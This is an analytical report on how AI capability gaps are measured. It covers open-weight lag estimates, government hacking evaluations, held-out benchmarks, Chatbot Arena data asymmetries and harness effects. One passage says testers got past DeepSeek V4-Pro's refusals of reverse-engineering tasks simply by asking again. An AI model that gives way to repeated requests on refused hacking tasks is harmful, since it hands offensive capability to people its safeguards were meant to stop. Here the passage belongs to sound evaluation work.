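log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 · log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), and C is pretraining compute. The period effect covers progress shared by all developers. Dividing a developer effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so its models performed like small developers' models with about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's multiple was 2.3.

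These multiples combine a developer's pretraining data, fine-tuning and use of teacher models, so they don't measure skill at post-training. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for compute and release period. On the hardest MATH problems the ratio was 186, which suggests that some models had been specially prepared for maths. Overall, compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores and the developer explained 14%, while 47% was unexplained. The unexplained part includes most differences in tuning, along with specialisation, chance and errors in the data.

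### Selection in leaderboard data

The 98% boundary reflects whatever produces the highest scores, including narrow preparation for the test. Leaving out the top 2% reduces the influence of a few unusual models, but not of a widespread practice. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found large early gains on benchmarks such as GSM8K, after which the boundaries stopped rising. By the third of the four periods they defined, extra compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. They suspect that the tests were too old or severely contaminated. A boundary on such a benchmark may mostly show how thoroughly people have prepared small models for it.

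They also looked for contamination in AIME 2025 by predicting each model's score from its result on MATH-500. Models released after the AIME questions became public did not score clearly higher than predicted, but with 90 models the test could have missed a modest effect. It would also miss any preparation that raised both scores together.

Leaderboard entries are not a random sample of what developers have trained. If teams submit only the better half of their models, the 98th percentile of the submitted models is the 99th percentile of all the models they trained, and a developer who relies on the boundary will expect too much from an ordinary attempt. The boundary could also be too low, because a company with unusually good methods may never submit its models. The additional 2,400 models don't remove this problem, since Zhang, Jin and colleagues chose them mainly by the number of likes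 on Hugging Face and added recent releases from well-known laboratories.

### Closed models and unknown compute

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their pretraining compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from a single outside website for 16 models. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the most capable model in their data, is 10^27.6 FLOPs. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The regression attributes an increase of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by GPT-4.5 being less efficient than expected. If GPT-4.5's true compute was ten times lower, the contribution of compute falls to about 2.1, and the model looks correspondingly more efficient. The researchers reached similar general conclusions without the 16 models, but that analysis can't measure those models' efficiency.

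Their estimate for OpenAI as a developer is even less certain. It corresponds to about 10 times the compute efficiency of small developers, but the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 550 times. The data therefore don't show whether OpenAI uses compute more or less efficiently than small developers.

Pretraining compute is also a poorer basis for comparison when developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data did not capture the compute those models use while reasoning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues examined frontier models with known or estimated compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose with pretraining compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME showed no such pattern. Analysts using the Epoch Capabilities Index compare models by score and release date, which requires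 no compute figures.

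## How far released open-weight models trail the frontier

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag of major open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026.

### From a score to a number of days

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By 3 December, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi.

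A gap in points and a gap in time can change independently. If Anthropic had released a model with a score of 400 that day, the gap in points would have doubled to 63. The lag would still have been 93 days, because the date when a closed model first reached 337 would not have changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the US, scored 323. It trailed the leader by 45 points, about one and a half times Kimi's gap, but its lag of 177 days was nearly twice Kimi's.

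The best closed score rises in steps, so a small difference in an open-weight model's score can change its lag by months. In an invented example, the best closed score is 320 from 1 June and 340 from 1 September. An open-weight model released on 4 November would be 156 days behind if it scored 320, but 64 days behind if it scored 321.

The lag also depends on the date used to calculate it. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Kimi was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure is how long it took for an open-weight model to match a closed one, while the 93-day figure is how far behind someone was in December if they could use only open-weight models.

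For the same reason, the average lag over all days is longer than the average over release days. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind the frontier at release, the lag would grow from 64 to 124 days between releases and average 94 days.

Some developers announce a model before they publish its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's lag is therefore two weeks shorter if measured to the announcement than if measured to the release of the weights, which is the date Raschka uses.

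At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier on his measure, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. Four models are too few to show a trend.

All this assumes that scores from different years are on the same scale. Raschka took his scores from the Progress Index v1 of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1. Raschka explains that in version 5.0, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the total. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, so a version that gave science more weight would lower its total even if the model stayed the same.

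### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with changing benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of them have scores on several. If one model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch can use its scores to help estimate how much harder the second is, and so compare models tested on only one of them.

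Epoch AI assumes that the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how fast the expected score changes as capability moves away from the difficulty.

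A test's slope determines how large a given ECI gap looks on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 142 | 43% | 33% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 8-point gap in ECI corresponds to a gap of 16 percentage points on WeirdML and 39 on ARC-AGI. On a test that is very easy or very hard for both models, their scores would barely differ.

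Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The formula leaves the scale arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Other models' values change when new scores are added. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 had an ECI of 139.6 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 142.2 in the May 2026 table. Its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 10.4 points to 7.8 although neither model had changed, so gaps from different tables aren't strictly comparable.

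When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held, a model with an 8-point lead would handle tasks about three times as long.

### Epoch AI's estimate for general capability

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points) since January. Eight points is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

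For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysts took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. They counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

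This rule favors the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up even if it beats a closed model in only 80 samples out of 1,000. A model with few benchmark scores also has a less certain ECI, which makes the 5% mark easier to pass against a slightly better closed model. When the analysts required the open-weight model's ECI estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

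Converting the gap from points to time supports the longer figure. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to roughly six to nine months. The four-month figure is therefore best read as the time since closed models became clearly better than the best open-weight model, not the time needed to gain 8 points.

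Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an estimated ECI of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has an estimated ECI of 153.5. These estimates put Kimi more than five months behind. But the models' 90% intervals overlap by more than eight points, so a lenient reader might well consider them level, and Kimi could even be the better model.

Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the true lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than expected from their public scores, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

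In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and about 7 points, averaged over the period since January 2023. The increase to four months is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind, especially since the earlier figure averages almost three years and the later one five months. Epoch AI has since published estimates for narrower fields. Its index *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

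### Hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, published its first public estimate of the lag, which covers cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June, with earlier closed models on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

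The 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI classed 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. The match at the expert level is rather uncertain because that level has only eight tasks, so consistently solving one more adds 12.5 points. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to allow comparison with older results. When it used the full set and raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight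 model still matched the same closed models.

In the simulated attacks, a model starts with access to a network and must work through it without help. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this network must then be at least seven months, so AISI's overall range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier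 cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost completed the attack.

AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The results also don't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't get past a particular defence or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so success on them wouldn't guarantee success against a well-protected company.

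The testers acknowledge that they did nothing specific to get the best performance from the open-weight models and probably underestimated them, though they think only slightly. The gpt-oss experiment gives some support for that view, although models that have had less tuning may have more left to gain.

In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months. The lag in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed since then, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly.

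A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched the closed models from before the jump. Its four-month lag was short by past standards, but the gap in ability between it and the best closed models may well have been larger than when open-weight models were six months behind. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether later open-weight models will make a similar jump.

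### Later estimates for cybersecurity

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It evaluated GLM-5.2 in the same month as AISI and found it similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, as AISI had on short tasks. That match implies a lag of about four months. In overall capability, CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

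The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, the model did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model by then. Epoch AI used a separate index, the Cyber ECI, which applies much the same statistics as the general index to hacking tests, many of which are not in the general index. Epoch AI originally built the Cyber ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a program that exploits a known kind of flaw.

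GLM-5.3 has a longer lag than GLM-5.2, even though it is newer and has better hacking scores. The two lags come from different tests, which could fully explain the gap. Steps in the closed frontier may also explain it, because an open-weight model that improves without reaching the next step gets a longer lag if it comes out later. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and a lag of six to seven months before that falls in January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. If Epoch AI counted from the release, both GLM models had caught up with roughly the same group of closed models, and neither had reached the level of the April jump.

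### Why the estimates differ

None of these estimates involved extra training for either side, but the testing conditions were not always equal.

| Published | Estimate by | Domain | Open-weight models | Method | Preparation of each side | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best available, 2023–2025 | ECI, averaged over time | As released; test set-ups vary | 3 months |
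| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | As released; test set-ups vary | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model: GPT-5.2 | As released | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model: Opus 4.6 | As released | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks; closest closed models: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Same token limits; open models not tuned | 4 and 5 months |
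| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks; closest closed model: Opus 4.5 | Same token limits; open models not tuned | Almost 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best tested | 60 photographs | As released | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | As released; test set-ups vary | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index; first closed model at that level: Claude Fable 5.1 | As released | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

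The lag depends on the domain because developers put their effort into different things. Coding and maths have many public tests and answers that a program can check, so they are natural targets for any developer. Fewer companies have probably trained their models to interpret photographs of half-built furniture. Open-weight models trail by seven months on the furniture test, compared with four on the general index, although the furniture test is small enough for a few questions to change the result.

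Long tasks tend to magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step of an attack right 98% of the time and another 95%. If an attack needs 32 successful steps in a row without retries, the better model completes it in 52% of attempts and the other in 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker. It would still help explain why GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but fell behind it in the simulated network.

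The rule for choosing a reference model can also explain differences of two months or more between estimates, as Epoch AI's change from four months to six shows. Raschka requires a closed model to match or exceed the open-weight model's score. AISI looks for a closed model with comparable performance, which leaves more to judgement. Some estimates are for a single release, while others are averages over many days, during which the leading open-weight model gets older.

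Another difficulty is deciding which closed models to count. Raschka includes only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If Anthropic had used a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, Moonshot would have been about four months behind Anthropic's researchers instead of two. Open-weight developers also keep finished models private for a time, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so a comparison between laboratories would need to account for private use on both sides. It is also not always clear whether a model counts as released. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company without that access could have a smaller lead over a hobbyist with GLM-5.3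 than the lag suggests.

Refusals can distort the results in either direction. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by asking again. Counting the refusals as failures would have made the model look weaker than it is. Closed models often have additional safeguards outside the model, such as filters that stop a conversation. If testers leave these on, the closed model loses points for tasks it could do, and the open model's lag looks too short. That lower score is the relevant one for a criminal who can use only the public version, but testers need to turn the filters off to measure what each model can do.

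Running different models with the same token limit can cost very different amounts. At the developers' listed prices, a run of 100 million tokens in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek about 70 times and would need only one of those runs to succeed. AISI's results don't show how far the best of 70 runs would get.

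### Why a lag can't be divided into pretraining and post-training

In these tests, the best open-weight models performed about as well as publicly available closed models from two to seven months earlier. Security teams can use this lag to estimate roughly how soon others will be able to use today's best hacking tools without restrictions.

A lag compares finished models, so very different causes can produce the same number. An open-weight model that is six months behind might have a base model as good as the closed developer's but much weaker post-training, or a much worse base model with excellent post-training that makes up part of the difference. Improving the post-training could let the developer catch up quickly in the first case, but would soon bring little further gain in the second. Fitting the ECI to more benchmarks would not help distinguish these cases, because the index uses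 only the scores of released models.

GLM-5.3 comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as announcing that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai claimed an improvement of about 50% on its own coding benchmark. If Z.ai's account is right, two months of progress at the frontier of open-weight models required no new pretraining.

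That still doesn't show how much of the remaining lag further post-training could remove. The closed models ahead of GLM-5.3 may lead because they have better base models, more of the same kind of post-training, or both. Applying equal post-training to GLM-5.3's base model and a closed one could settle this, but outsiders have no access to the closed base models.

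## Unseen tests and common test conditions as checks on tuned scores

An outside evaluator who can't retrain a closed model can still choose the test questions and conditions. Using questions that no developer has seen reduces the benefit of preparing for a particular benchmark. Testing every model under the same conditions keeps differences in tools, memory or thinking time from being mistaken for differences between the models. The evaluator can run both checks through a provider's ordinary service, without access to the weights.

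### The US government's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Semafor's *View* compares public benchmarks to take-home tests because it is fairly easy to cheat on them. CAISI (2026) evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of which were held out. One was a "semi-private" set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, an unpublished benchmark built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

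| Test (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Software: PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
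| Maths: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Maths: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Maths: SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and roughly matched it in science. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the two held-out tests and in hacking, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of Epoch AI's index formula that gives every task the same slope. On the resulting capability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time. CAISI used data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks to draw separate trend lines for the best US and Chinese models, and estimated that the Chinese models lag by about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro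 performed much like GPT-5.

In DeepSeek's own technical report, the model looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI's account differs from this by six months, but both sets of scores could be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. The main difference is that DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, while CAISI committed to its list before it had any results.

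CAISI's estimate also depends on its weights. It weights the five fields equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one of the nine tests. If those nine tests alone decided the result, two tests on which DeepSeek did badly would carry two fifths of the weight, while the three maths tests would share one fifth. An estimate based mostly on maths would show a much shorter lag.

### The agency's interest in the result

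CAISI's report shows a widening gap between US and Chinese models, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that the independent Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. This objection disputes the trend more than the existence of a lag. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations, including Epoch AI's index, have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year.

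The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The agency belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and it announced an earlier DeepSeek evaluation under a headline saying it had found "shortcomings and risks". It is less clear which way such an agenda would push the numbers, since an official who wanted to advertise American models would prefer a long lag, while one who wanted to warn of a Chinese threat might prefer a short one. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

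Committing to the tests in advance protects well against bias, but outsiders still can't check whether PortBench's tasks suit some models better than others, or whether CAISI marks the answers fairly. Cursor's private benchmark has the same weakness. Keeping a test secret stops developers from preparing for it, but it also means that readers have to trust the result, at least until a second group finds something similar with its own private questions.

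### What a drop on unseen tests can mean

DeepSeek scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and 44% on PortBench, which tests translating a program into another language. The 30-point gap has several possible explanations. The model may have memorised answers to the public test. Its developer may have trained it heavily on repairing software, which would help less with translation. PortBench may also be a harder test.

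Closed models can help to tell these apart if they take the same two tests. If PortBench is just harder, a closed model with a similar public score should fall by about as much. If DeepSeek's public score owes more to preparation than the closed model's does, DeepSeek should fall further:

excess drop = (public score − unseen score) of the open-weight model − (public score − unseen score) of the closed model

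GPT-5.5 scored 3 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 19 lower and GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 lower. DeepSeek's excess drop is therefore 27 points against GPT-5.5, 11 against Opus 4.6 and −2 against GPT-5.4 mini. The last comparison is the most informative because GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, started only one point below DeepSeek. On this evidence, DeepSeek's software score was no more inflated than GPT-5.4 mini's. The large gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 on PortBench may have already existed without showing on SWE-bench Verified, where all four models scored between 73% and 81%.

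Equal drops don't rule out tuning to the public test, since OpenAI may have prepared GPT-5.4 mini for it just as thoroughly. The comparison also rests on only one pair of tests. PortBench, unlike SWE-bench Verified, gives partial credit, so its percentages are not simply shares of tasks solved, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens on it.

Evaluators need a third test, with new questions of the same kind, to distinguish memorising answers from practising that kind of question. For SWE-bench, these could be recent bugs in programs that the benchmark doesn't use. Changing the format of a familiar question, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose. CAISI's nine tests include no such intermediate test.

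A hard public benchmark can also separate models that look alike on easier ones. A later joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a large gap on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Anyone could have prepared for these tasks, so the novelty of the questions can't explain Kimi K3's deficit.

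### Unequal practice for a test with new questions

Chatbot Arena would seem hard to prepare for, because its users write new prompts every day. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that model *i* beats model *j* = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with a strength π of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three quarters of their meetings.

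Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that many new prompts closely resembled earlier ones, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Recent Arena data is therefore useful for preparing a model for the next month's prompts, and some developers get much more of it than others. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can often request only 20% of the data. The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

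They measured how much the data helps by fine-tuning one base model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of equal size. They then compared the tuned models with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

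With the base model and amount of training fixed, changing the training data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve knowledge as measured by MMLU. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to the Arena. MMLU is a narrow check on that claim, because a model could become more useful in conversation without learning more facts. The result is better evidence for the effect of training on the test task. A company with more Arena data can raise its score on Arena-like prompts further than a rival with the same base model and less data.

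LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an automatic judge and doesn't represent the live Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation covers models tuned in many different ways, so it doesn't guarantee that a model tuned specifically on Arena data will gain as much with human voters as with the GPT-4o judge.

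LMArena also disputes the figures for data access, saying that open models make up 40.9% of the Arena. The disagreement is largely about categories, because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. The fully open-source models received another 8.9% of the data, which brings the total for the two groups to 38.6%.

The sharper disagreement is about private tests. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models in the Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best will tend to pick one that was lucky with its voters. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but publishing only the best of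 several noisy scores still inflates the result. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of ten identical submissions would on average score about 16 points too high.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues found gains of 50 to 100 points in simulations, but these depend on how much they assumed the versions to differ, an assumption LMArena calls arbitrary. LMArena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in after release. New votes would correct for luck, but a company would still gain from having chosen, from many versions, the one that Arena users actually prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit of the site because it helps companies find their best models, but it is another form of unequal preparation when comparing families.

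Even the questions differ between models. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model keeps the rating it earned on older prompts. By Singh and colleagues' count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena runs the site. They agree on some remedies. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly, and if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it plans to label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

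### One model, two harnesses

Results on a test with unseen questions can still vary widely depending on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games take many moves, and the harness controls what the model remembers from one move to the next.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can keep using its earlier work.

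The two headline scores come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize also published scores for both harnesses at the same settings, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
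| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points to one model's score. That is slightly more than the gap between the leading models of two families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.2%, about 32 points below Astra's score in the Standard harness.

A harness can also reverse the order of two families. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, far behind Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction. This comparison wasn't matched either, because OpenAI ran the test itself and compared the result with Opus 5's official score. But the official test may not have been even-handed. It discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and there was a dispute over whether ARC Prize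 had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

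The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's score. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra more than 98%. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but the same kind of memory clearly did not bring Sol, the older model, close to Astra.

Testing models in a common harness shows how they perform with the same kind of memory, though the harness may suit some models better than others. A score from a provider's own harness is closer to what its customers can get. When a closed model is compared with an open-weight one, however, that score may include the effect of software that doesn't come with the open-weight model's downloaded weights. Someone running the open-weight model would have to build something similar, and a tester who doesn't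 will probably overstate the gap between the models themselves.

### Matching the test-time budget

Even in the same harness, models may use very different amounts of computation on a question. Evaluators can try to match the effort setting, the number of tokens or the cost, but matching one usually leaves the others unequal.

The effect of the effort setting on Astra's score depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points, while in the Provider Adapter, the scores at all four settings were within 1.5 points of one another. Testing Astra at medium effort and a rival at maximum would therefore put Astra at a large disadvantage in the Standard harness but hardly any in the Provider Adapter. The Standard run at maximum effort also cost 46% less than the one at medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

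One company's "max" effort setting may allow much more reasoning than another's, so CAISI also gave every model the same token budget in its agent tests, weighting some tokens more heavily than others. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking test, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', and suggests that prompts, agent software and token budgets explain this.

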